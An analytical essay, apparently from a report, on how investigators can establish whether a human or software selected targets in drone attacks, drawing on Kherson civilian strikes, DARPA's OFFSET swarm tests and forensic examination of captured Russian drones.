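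In January 2025 a 33-year-old man walking in Kherson city saw a drone following him and hid under a tree. The drone stopped above him, and he jumped aside just before it released an explosive, which badly wounded his leg. A Russian Telegram channel posted video of the attack. In other attacks, operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping an explosive. In the village of Stanislav, a drone injured a man on a moped. While an ambulance crew was giving him first aid, a drone dropped two explosives on the ambulance.

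The commission judged that the videos could only have come from the attacking drones' own feeds, which let a remote pilot see the target live. Most attacks took place in daylight, and in the incidents the commission investigated, the drones followed and struck people who were visibly civilian, with no soldiers or military equipment nearby. From this evidence, the commission concluded that the operators knew they were attacking civilians and intended to do so.

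The Telegram posts supported this conclusion. The channels appeared to belong to the attacking units or people close to them, and one had more than 50,000 followers. They announced a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a target and celebrated the strikes afterwards. "Our hunters have been working since early morning," one channel wrote under a video of an attack on a bus.

The commission needed to establish intent for its finding of war crimes and crimes against humanity. It did not discuss whether software might have selected the victims. It was natural to assume that modified consumer drones were remotely controlled, and the channels had also posted pictures of the drones with their remote controllers.

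In September 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine extended its findings to similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river, according to the United Nations' *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025). In May it had said that the attacks might amount to the forcible transfer of the population, but its later report to the General Assembly found that the Russian authorities had coordinated the attacks to drive civilians out. A year later such videos were still appearing and Russia had ignored 41 requests from the commission, according to Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026), who reported for the Ukrainian news site Babel.

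The commission could work without Russia's help partly because Ukraine cooperated and survivors were willing to talk. It also investigated Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in the part of the province that Russia holds. Russia gave it neither information nor access, so it could not repeat the work it had done on the Ukrainian side of the river, and it could not corroborate the allegations. Its failure to corroborate them is therefore weak evidence about whether the attacks happened.

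Human control did not protect civilians from drone attacks in Kherson. The pilots could see their targets clearly and often had time to reconsider, but they deliberately hit cyclists and ambulances. These attacks were already crimes, and a rule requiring a person to choose every target would not have made them lawful.

### Why a missing operator is hard to prove

A person in control may leave traces, such as a voice on an intercepted radio channel or a video with the pilot's comments. One good trace can be enough to show that somebody chose the target in a particular attack. Finding no traces is much weaker evidence that nobody did, because many operators say nothing on an open channel and publish nothing.

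The difference can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an investigator starts by assuming a 10 per cent chance that software chose the target. An attack under human control leaves a trace of the operator that outsiders find in 30 per cent of cases, and an autonomous attack produces a misleading trace in 1 per cent. If the investigator finds a trace, the chance that software chose the target falls to

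(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.4 per cent.

If the investigator finds none, the chance rises only to

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 14 per cent.

The asymmetry depends on how often operators leave traces that outsiders can find. If outsiders found one after 99 per cent of attacks under human control, finding none would raise the chance that an attack was autonomous from 10 to about 92 per cent. Detection this reliable would require something like continuous radio monitoring of a drone that cannot attack without a link. The Libya panel had nothing comparable, so it would have learned little even if it had searched for signs of an operator and found none.

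An intercepted order to launch drones in a search setting would be strong direct evidence that software chose a target, and so would a flight log or a confession by a member of the launch crew. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recommends looking for intelligence on such orders and plans, as well as for outward clues such as very fast reactions or very large numbers of drones. But the attacker holds the orders and logs, and outsiders can't count on getting them. Pilots in Kherson had a reason to make their role public, because the videos helped to terrify the population, but an army that had secretly broken a ban on autonomous attacks would have strong reason to keep quiet.

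The 300 Kherson videos are not a random sample of the attacks, because the channels chose what to post. If a drone had picked a victim by itself, the unit might never have published the recording. The videos are therefore strong evidence about the attacks they show but weaker evidence about the others, although the survivors' accounts and the type of drone make autonomous attacks unlikely among those too.

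### Would better software weaken the Kherson finding?

Some of the signs that pointed to a pilot in Kherson would be weaker evidence if the drones had better software. This is most true of pursuit, since tracking software can follow a cyclist round a corner without a pilot's help. Better tracking would make it harder to tell whether a person or software was steering, but the finding that a person chose the victim could stand, because a person still picks the target that the software tracks.

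Software that searches for its own targets would weaken the inference more. A drone instructed to attack anyone moving in a certain street would also chase people, and it might hover over the tree where it had lost sight of a man. Waiting for passengers to open their car doors is harder to explain this way. Programmers could write a rule for it, but without some sign that they did, a pilot watching the screen is the simpler explanation.

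The footage's value as evidence depends on how it reached the people who posted it. A drone that explodes on impact destroys any recording on board, so video from its own camera up to the explosion must have arrived by radio. Someone could have been watching live, but the video link doesn't prove that anyone was. A drone that drops its charge and returns could bring back a recording that nobody saw until later. The on-screen flight data in many of the Kherson videos matched DJI's displays, which suggests that the footage came from a pilot's screen, but a forger could add such data afterwards.

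The threats on Telegram would be more ambiguous if drones searched for their own targets. In 2024 a drone unit posted, "Everything that moves will be destroyed," which was evidence of what its pilots meant to do. The same words could also describe the targets set for a searching drone, which might then hit the same mixture of buses, bicycles and ambulances.

In that case, there could still be evidence of a criminal policy, but there would be weaker evidence of human control in each attack. A commander who sends drones to attack any vehicle in an inhabited town can hardly claim that the civilian victims were an accident. But no pilot would have seen the victims' faces, so a prosecutor would instead have to prove what the commander knew about the software.

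This casts little doubt on the commission's findings about 2024 and early 2025, unless those modified consumer drones could already search for people and attack them on their own. For attacks with newer drones, investigators will need other evidence to support the same kind of video. They would have to show that the model could not select targets by itself, for instance by examining captured drones, or that a pilot was in command when the explosive fell.

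## A swarm experiment and the outward signs of autonomy

When a state withholds its logs and orders, observers may still learn something from the outward signs Kallenborn recommends, which are very fast reactions and very large numbers of drones. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) treats two similar signs as grounds for asking a state for its records of an attack. His second sign is narrower than Kallenborn's, a swarm that splits into so many independent groups that steering them would take an unrealistic number of operators. Radio silence is a third possible sign, since a drone under radio control needs a signal.

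The sign based on numbers depends on how many drones one person can handle. An American military programme has tested this.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the OFFSET programme from 2017 to develop swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots for use in towns. Two contractor teams tested their swarms in mock towns at army training sites. The last exercise was at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

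Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe the exercise from the perspective of the team led by the company Raytheon BBN. One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset that displayed a model of the town with icons for the vehicles. The commander sat in a building and could not see the vehicles directly. Two people who had helped develop the system took turns in the role.

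The researchers wanted to know whether the job overloaded the commander. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background sound. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

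Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent, were in the overload range. The longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while the commander was struggling with a failing network. Overload was more frequent during a shift when visitors came to watch and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. It accounted for 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes of that shift. Adams and her colleagues answer yes, without qualification, to the question in their title.

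The measurements have weaknesses. They cover two people who knew the system unusually well. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the figures for visual workload, which is probably a large part of the job, came from an older model of a person supervising a single drone. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift. Rain forced the team to hold four of the twelve shifts in a hotel conference room using only simulated vehicles.

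In the measured shifts with a single commander, the swarm passed the figure of 100 only if simulated vehicles are counted. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) lists the team's whole fleet as 139 drones and 44 ground robots. On the visitors' day, the commander had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated. On the last day, 140 real vehicles were available, but two commanders shared the work.

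A simulated vehicle is a fair substitute for a real one in a study of workload, because the commander gives it the same orders. It is somewhat easier to manage, since other vehicles never block its way. But an observer outside the town would have seen only the real vehicles.

The other team, from Northrop Grumman, brought 274 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how, at the start of one mission, a single operator deployed every available vehicle with nine orders. But a separate commander decided what the swarm should do, and an engineer was responsible for the vehicles' condition.

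### Supervising a swarm is different from approving attacks

The commanders could manage so many vehicles because they did not fly them. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it. For example, an order to survey a building sends four drones to look at the walls and a fifth to look at the roof. Software assigns the nearest suitable drones, and each drone plans its own path. A drone with a low battery can call for a replacement and fly home without bothering the commander.

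Starting a prepared plan hardly changed the commander's workload, but picking out individual vehicles was much harder. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the automatic assignment was unreliable and they had to hand-pick a group for every order.

The exercise also included mock attacks. Coded tags on walls and boxes represented civilians, enemy fighters, explosive devices and other objects, and the vehicles carried Bluetooth transmitters in place of weapons. When a camera recognised a tag, software looked up its meaning and triggered the required response. The commanders ordered some of the attacks themselves, such as one on a fortified target that several drones had to approach together. In Northrop Grumman's system, an operator could order the swarm to deal with a threat with a gesture on the map, and the software chose the threat nearest to the gesture.

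A commander has to look at the target to approve an attack properly, but the swarm's commanders could see little. Raytheon's team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles kept losing contact. Indoors there was no connection at all. During one network failure, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one of the commanders said afterwards. The coded tags also made recognition far easier than it would be in a war. Adams and her colleagues expect a system that has to recognise real objects to make more false identifications, and dealing with these might add to the commander's work.

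The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. If 100 drones each attacked a different target during a 20-minute flight, a person approving every attack would have at most 12 seconds per target. If a careful look took a minute, the job would need five people working without a break. The workload in the experiment was low largely because the software did work the commander would otherwise have done, so it is not evidence that a commander could judge 100 targets.

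This makes a large number of drones a weaker sign of autonomy. Kallenborn writes that people are unlikely to have the mental capacity to control or coordinate hundreds of drones at once. OFFSET suggests that one person can coordinate several dozen real drones, and perhaps more, if software flies them. A mass of drones is therefore good evidence that software is steering, but weak evidence about who picked the targets. Staff officers may have chosen a target for each drone the week before. It is also possible that each drone has its own pilot. Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones, and an observer rarely knows how many people are flying them.

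Kallenborn acknowledges that drones on preset GPS routes could produce a similar effect, so he suggests watching whether a mass of drones changes its behaviour in response to events. But the OFFSET vehicles did this all the time. They planned new paths around obstacles, and drones that a mock enemy had disabled flew back to the launch area by themselves. Neither behaviour involved choosing a target. A change of target would be more revealing. If forty drones leave their courses at the same moment to attack forty lorries that arrived after the launch, either forty people reacted together or software made the choice. Altmann's sign, independent groups pursuing different targets, is closer to this because such groups need more human attention than one large formation.

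### Which reactions are too fast for a person

For a person to control a drone's response to something new, the camera must capture the scene, the picture must reach the operator, the operator must recognise the object and decide, and the command must travel back, all before the drone responds. Altmann estimates seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought. These figures are typical for a deliberate decision, but an observer who wants to rule out a person needs to know the shortest time in which a person could respond.

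Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, measured the eye movements and steering of 21 experienced pilots in a racing simulator. Their steering commands followed their eye movements by 220 milliseconds on average. This delay applies to steering round a racecourse, where pilots don't have to work out what an object is or decide whether to attack it.

The table uses their measurement for the pilot's steering time. All the other inputs are invented.

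| Step | Correcting course, short link | Choosing a new target, short link | Choosing a new target, slow link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the scene | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Picture reaches the operator | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 1 s |
| Operator recognises, decides and acts | 0.22 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Command reaches the drone | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 1 s |
| Total | 0.37 s | 2.15 s | 4.05 s |

If a drone turns towards a lorry a tenth of a second after the lorry first comes into view, it has reacted too fast for a pilot to be steering it, even over a link with no delay. Some defensive weapons also have to react faster than a person can. A rocket fired at a tank from 60 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives after 0.2 seconds, so no one has time to approve shooting it down. Observers should leave a margin before they call a response impossible for a person, because the human reaction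 time of 220 milliseconds is an average and some reactions are faster.

Few drone attacks are that fast. The pilots in Kherson often had many seconds to react. A response half a second after a target appears is harder to interpret, because a pilot could have steered that quickly but would hardly have had time to check what the target was. It would therefore give more reason to doubt the quality of the pilot's judgement than to doubt that there was a pilot.

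A slow response proves even less, because an owner who wants an autonomous attack to look human-controlled could add a two-second delay to the program.

### A fast reaction to an earlier decision

A reaction too fast for a person may still carry out a decision that a person made earlier. Suppose an operator marks a lorry on the screen and the drone's tracking software takes over. The lorry brakes and swerves, and the drone corrects its course within 50 milliseconds. No pilot could react that fast, so the correction shows that software was steering at that moment, but it doesn't show whether a person or software chose the target.

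A commander may also authorise attacks on a type of target in advance. For example, a drone is programmed to attack any tank that leaves a certain barracks before noon, and it dives as soon as a tank drives through the gate. A person has authorised the attack in general terms, but the software selects the tank, so the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon.

An observer therefore needs to know whether the drone reacted to a new target or to movement by one it was already following. The video may not show this. A lorry that seems to appear from behind a barn may have been visible to the drone for a minute, from a different angle or through a thermal camera, and the operator may have chosen it as a target during that minute. To time the reaction correctly, the observer needs to know when the drone first detected the lorry, and the best evidence for that is in the drone's own data.

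### Silent drones with pilots, and signals without drones

Some drones are radio-silent because their pilots control them through a thin glass fibre that unwinds as the drone flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio link to detect or jam. These fibre-optic drones have become common in the war in Ukraine. A receiver near the front would pick up no control signal from one, although a person may be steering it until impact. Fibre left across a field is better evidence of a pilot than anything the receiver could record.

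Drones on preset routes are silent for a different reason. Before launch, someone enters the coordinates of a target, such as a fuel depot, and the drone flies there by satellite navigation, with no need for a control link. Engineers call this autonomous flight too, so the term can mislead. *Threats from and Countermeasures for Unmanned Aerial and Underwater Vehicles* distinguishes drones that follow predetermined waypoints from those whose onboard AI makes decisions in real time, but the two can't be distinguished with a radio receiver.

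Jamming makes radio silence even harder to interpret. Where jamming is heavy, armies have good reason to use fibre-optic cables, preset routes and software that can finish an attack without a link. Drones that are silent but attack targets chosen by people are therefore likely to be most common where autonomous weapons would be most useful.

A radio signal can mislead in the other direction. NASA's *Classifying Aircraft using Velocity Data with Support Vector Machines* notes that passive radio detection works only on radio-controlled drones and that an adversary can fool it with false signals. One experiment suggests that even an idle controller may fool a detector. In *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026), researchers trained a detector to distinguish a drone linked to its controller from background radio. It scored 0.992, where 1 is perfect. They then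 switched on a controller with no drone connected to it, a situation absent from the training data. The detector reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans.

The result applies to one detector, and others may do better. But it suggests that an army could easily fake human control by leaving controllers running near the launch site while its drones search for targets by themselves. High accuracy scores in this field also need care because of data leakage, in which information from the test recordings gets into the training data and makes a detector look better than it is. Shulman (2026) studies this problem in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*

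### Recognising a pilot from the flight

A person and an autopilot might fly differently enough for an observer to tell them apart. Multirotor drones on automatic missions tend to fly in straight lines between points, while human pilots fly more curved paths. The difference largely disappears with fixed-wing drones. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to directly test how accurately an observer can tell from a drone's flight path or radio signal whether a person or an autopilot is flying it, though there is research on related questions.

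In an older experiment, researchers recorded the radio control signals while twenty trained pilots flew a research drone along three different paths. According to *Drone pilot identification by classifying radio control signals*, the best program identified the right pilot about 90 per cent of the time, though its accuracy depended on the path. People evidently have recognisable habits at the controls. But every flight had a human pilot, so the experiment didn't test how often the program would mistake an autopilot for a person. The method also needs a control signal, which a drone that searches on its own may not have.

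Newer methods can infer more from a drone's signals and movements. *A Transformer-Based Conditional GAN with Multiple Instance Learning for UAV Signal Detection* (2025) uses intercepted radio signals to recognise what a remotely controlled drone is doing. *Count Every Rotation and Every Rotation Counts* (2025) works without a radio signal. Its system estimates how fast each propeller is turning and infers the command the drone is carrying out, such as a roll or a turn. The system's reading of a roll would be much the same whether a pilot or a program ordered it.

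Researchers have studied the question more directly in cars. For *Are you a robot?* (2024), they collected simulator data from licensed drivers at a steering wheel and from an automated driving program, then trained software to distinguish them. *SVBRD-LLM* (2025) describes another attempt to identify self-driving vehicles by their behaviour. Cars are a favourable case because they share roads and traffic rules, which makes their behaviour easy to compare. A military drone may fly a different kind of route on every mission, and its owner can change the software to defeat a known test.

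Skill is not a dependable sign of autonomy either. *On Your Own* (2025) compares an autonomous racing drone with three human pilots. The drone had better average lap times and a higher average top speed, but one pilot achieved the best individual results. In the arena where the researchers took measurements, the drone completed every run without a crash, while the pilots had several accidents. An observer might notice such consistency over many flights, but an attack drone that explodes on impact makes only one.

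Even a perfect test for human piloting would not show whether a person or a program chose the target. Software may be tracking a target that a person selected, and a pilot may be pursuing one that a program selected.

### How much one sign should change an observer's mind

A sign can be common in autonomous attacks and still be weak evidence, because remote attacks may show it too. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a sign such as radio silence appears in 80 per cent of autonomous attacks and 30 per cent of remote ones, and that one attack in ten is autonomous. Among 1,000 attacks, 100 are autonomous and 80 of those show the sign. The other 900 are remote, and 270 of those show it. The probability that an attack with the sign was autonomous is then

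80 / (80 + 270) ≈ 23 per cent.

The sign raises the probability from 10 to 23 per cent, but an observer who accused the attacker every time it appeared would be wrong in more than three cases out of four. The sign might still be a reasonable basis for requesting records.

If every autonomous attack showed the sign, the probability that an attack showing it was autonomous would rise only to 27 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the sign appeared in just 1 per cent of remote attacks, the probability would be about 90 per cent. The probability also depends on how common autonomous attacks are. With the sign's original rates, it would be 73 per cent if half of all attacks were autonomous.

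Combining signs can help. If a second sign had the same frequencies as the first and were independent of it, seeing both would raise the probability from 23 to 44 per cent. In practice the gain is often smaller because the signs have a common cause. Tracking software makes a drone quick to react and also lets it fly without a link, so a remote attack that shows one of these signs is more likely to show the other.

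Observers could instead look for a rarer pattern, such as many drones turning within a fraction of a second towards targets that arrived after launch. Suppose this pattern appears in 10 per cent of autonomous attacks and 0.5 per cent of remote ones. Seeing it would raise the probability that an attack was autonomous from 10 to 69 per cent, but 90 per cent of autonomous attacks would not show it.

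## What captured Russian drones reveal

Examining a captured drone may reveal when it first detected its target, which an observer can't always tell from a video. Russia and Ukraine lose huge numbers of drones, and some come down almost intact. Whoever recovers one can take it apart without its owner's permission.

In *Sherlock Drone*, a RUSI Journal article, Kallenborn and Plichta call this kind of study drone forensics. In an essay he drew from the article, Kallenborn explains how parts can show whether a weapon chose its own targets. He considers it strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously if it seems to have no means of receiving commands, and strong evidence that it cannot do so if it has no chip designed for AI. But finding such a chip doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because the chip may only steer it towards one that a person chose.

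The absence of evidence is more informative here than it was in Libya, because an examiner with a complete drone can expect to find any receiver it has.

### The V2U before and after it lost its modem

The V2U is a small propeller-driven attack drone that Russia first used in combat in February 2025, in the Sumy region of Ukraine. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists the parts that Ukraine's military intelligence found inside. They include a good camera, a laser sensor pointing at the ground, a 128-gigabyte drive and a Jetson Orin, a small computer the American company Nvidia makes for robots and image recognition. Ukrainian intelligence thought the drone could navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina,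 2025) reports that the agency called the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" the drone's key feature.

The parts alone did not establish that the drones chose their own targets. The drones also carried a router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which let a pilot watch live video and fly the drone by hand. The camera, the drive and the computer would have helped with navigation even if a person picked every target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* said that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its models had been trained well, but that there was probably "a lot of nuance" in the official assessment.

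Later evidence was much stronger. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in different months. Those from June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile network, while those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. The drones reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely used program that finds objects in images and labels them by type. A drone that recognises vehicles, carries a warhead and cannot receive orders is hard to explain as a remotely operated weapon, and CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system.

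The autumn drones are weak evidence about attacks in the spring, however. CSIS cites an incident in May 2025 as a sign that V2Us select their own targets. Seven reportedly came across vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled and then attacked. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems. An operator watching the video could have spotted the vehicles and redirected the drones. To rule that out, investigators would need wreckage or data from those seven drones.

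### The same computer in a Shahed and a Lancet

In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a new version of the Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. It had the serial number MS001. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports that it contained an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. A Ukrainian general goes much further in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, describing the MS001 as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own.

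The drone also had a radio modem, which let operators control it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away, according to UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*. The computer might have recognised targets, helped a pilot to aim, or processed the infrared picture, and the list of parts fits all of these. A year later, in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, called full automation of the Shahed "only a matter of time". His remark is hard to reconcile with the general's description, though he may have meant the whole fleet.

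The Lancet, a Russian drone that circles before diving at a vehicle or gun, shows even more clearly how little a processor reveals about human control. Ukrainian intelligence has found machine-vision computers similar to the V2U's in Lancets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*. Yet the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, which studied images of downed and dismantled Lancets, describes a weapon that targets remotely.

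According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where people select a target and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he could then switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. This is terminal guidance toward a target that a person chose. Lancets may not use it in every attack. The manufacturer credited them with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of such a strike thought a person had flown the last stretch.

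The operator's interview and the route that targeting data takes before launch were the best evidence of who chose the target, which nobody could have worked out from the circuit boards. Ukrainian intelligence was suitably careful when it found a Jetson Orin in the S-71 cruise missile in August 2026, saying that the part "may indicate" that Russia is introducing AI into the missile (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*).

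### Missing receivers and missing processors

A drone without a command receiver cannot receive new commands by radio after launch, but it may only be flying a preset route, as the basic Shahed does. Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026), a study of the antennas in Russian-made Shaheds, divides them into "autonomous" and manually controlled variants. "Autonomous" here refers to navigation, so a Shahed with that label is not necessarily an autonomous weapon.

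The missing antenna may also have a simpler explanation, which is that a pilot controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The Institute for the Study of War cites Beskrestnov's report that Russian forces were finishing tests of fibre-optic cables on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood and foam. An examiner who looked only for an antenna would miss that a pilot was controlling such a drone. The drone should still have a spool or a socket for the fibre, so the examiner should check for any way to receive commands.

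A modem can be misidentified even when investigators have it in hand. The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP), an online collection of weapon photographs, has an image of a radio module from a downed Gerbera, a cheap relative of the Shahed. The module was labelled as an industrial modem for fixed sites, but Ukrainian military analysts identified it as a more capable module for a mesh network, in which each drone can relay signals for the others (OSMP, 2025). Ukrainian intelligence found the same model of module in a Shahed that carried anti-aircraft missiles and could be steered by an operator in real time, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026).

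Kallenborn's inference from a missing AI chip works well for weapons that recognise targets by sight. For example, Kronshtadt advertised AI features and growing autonomy for its Orion, a large Russian drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced computing that onboard image recognition usually needs. CSIS concludes that the Orion is in practice a conventionally piloted aircraft. The specialists could check the advertising against the wreckage, which nobody had managed to do for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

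However, Kronshtadt had placed much of the advertised AI in the operator's workstation on the ground. If a program in the ground station found targets and sent the attack command itself, the drone could carry a plain receiver and no significant processor, and its wreckage would look like that of a remotely operated weapon. Finding a receiver therefore shows that the drone could receive commands, but not whether a person sent them.

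Some autonomous weapons also need no AI chip. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, searches for radar transmissions in an area chosen by a person and dives at their source, without a person selecting the specific radar. It doesn't need to interpret images because it follows the radar's signal. Ukrainian intelligence said in August 2026 that Russia had begun putting passive radar seekers on Shahed-type drones to attack air defences, Levytska reports. A Shahed with such a seeker and no Jetson could select a target that no person had picked. Kallenborn himself mentions that hobbyists have built autonomous sentry guns that fire paintballs, and that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills.

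So the inference holds only for targets that take substantial computing to recognise. An examiner has to ask what the weapon could sense and how much computing it would need to recognise the target from that signal. A missing image processor is strong evidence against autonomous targeting if the alleged target was a man on a bicycle, but weak evidence if it was a radar, which a weapon can detect by its emissions without processing images.

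### What the software in the Zaporizhzhia drones added

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack, which found that the Molniyas that struck the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six drones flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal.

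The parts alone ruled out most innocent explanations, but not the possibility that the camera and computer only guided the drones to fixed coordinates. The computer's contents were evidence against that too. It was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they could read what was on it. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. These included propane tanks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

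A list of target types is far better evidence of autonomous targeting than a processor is. An ordinary Molniya also has machine vision, but CSIS describes software that follows whatever contrasting, moving object the operator has locked on to. That software does not distinguish a tank from a tractor, so a list of target types would be useless in it. A program that looks for propane tanks, however, has to find one that no pilot has pointed out.

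How much the software decided remains debatable. According to Meduza, a person programs the drone to fly to a specific place, such as a petrol station, where it picks its final target. Russia could argue that a person chose the station and the software only chose where to hit it. That argument might succeed under the Geneva text, which exempts attacks on a specific target that a person has picked. It would fail if the drone was free to attack any propane tank it saw on the way. The difference should be visible in the code and mission settings, for instance as a boundary outside which the drone may not attack. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware says whether there was such a boundary.

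The deaths apparently resulted from a flying error rather than from the software's target selection. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. That may be right, but the victims might have died in the same way if a person had selected the tank beforehand and the software had only flown the drone.

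Examiners with a working module could learn more by testing it than from a first reading of its code. They could feed it recorded video of the drone's approach and see which object it steers towards, then add a bus or a pedestrian and see whether anything changes. Long War Journal suggests that the V2U attack on civilian vehicles in May 2025 happened either because the AI could not tell them from military ones or because someone had programmed it to treat them as targets. A bench test might show which explanation is right, but only if it used the version of the software that flew that day.

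### Why the software is often out of reach

Drones that work as intended blow up, so the best-preserved specimens are those that failed. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the AI drones did not detonate, and Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of them with the Nvidia modules still inside. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Officials said they had read that drone's computer as well, but outsiders saw only material from other drones.

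A drone's memory chip sometimes survives when the rest of the drone does not, and an examiner can remove it from the broken board and read it directly. Baibussinov, Abitova and Yesbergenov, who studied 43 drone storage devices, note that specialists have usually treated physical damage and corrupted files as separate problems, and propose a method that handles both. Encryption is a harder obstacle, because the data on even an undamaged chip is useless without the key. Ukraine was lucky to capture unencrypted Russian modules, and publicity about them gives Russia a good reason to encrypt the next ones. Kallenborn adds that advanced military drones may destroy themselves to protect secrets, and that investigators have no reference copies of military software to compare with what they find. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021) reported that drone forensics lacked both the tools and the procedures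 it needed.

Even if investigators read a module completely, they learn about only one drone on one day, and a model can change quickly. In February 2026 Beskrestnov reported a new Molniya with a mesh modem, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Molniya drones now seen carrying same equipment as Shahed drones* (2026). By early July he was reporting that Russia had begun using the version without a control antenna in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). Both versions are Molniyas, so an investigator can't tell from the name alone who picks the targets.

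The chance of missing search software falls slowly as examiners check more drones. If one drone in ten carries the software and examiners check ten drones picked at random, the chance that they find none with it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With thirty drones, it falls to about 4 per cent. Captured drones are not a random sample, however. Jamming brings down drones that depend on a radio link, so remotely operated drones will make up a larger share of a jammed collection than of all the drones in use.

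### Evidence from one side of the war

Nearly everything public about these weapons comes from Ukraine, which is fighting Russia and has several uses for the findings. Ukrainian intelligence publishes its lists of components to help other countries cut off the supply of foreign technology. The lists therefore carefully record who made each chip, since sanctions depend on that, but include much less about what the chip was doing. The Libya panel's evidence had a similar slant.

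Officials may also exaggerate for an audience at home. The general who called the MS001 a digital predator complained in the same statement about Ukraine's slow procurement of drones. Ukraine is not a neutral critic of autonomous weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Russia has had the chance to capture Ukrainian drones and make the same kind of accusation.

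The number of articles about a drone is a poor guide to the number of sources. Several specialist publications' accounts of the V2U repeat one release by Ukrainian intelligence. They also disagree on the name of the board that holds the Jetson, which Hubina calls the Leetop A203 and Long War Journal calls the A603. The discrepancy has no bearing on autonomy, but a clear photograph could settle it when more articles could not. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) likewise reports the Times's findings without adding a second investigation.

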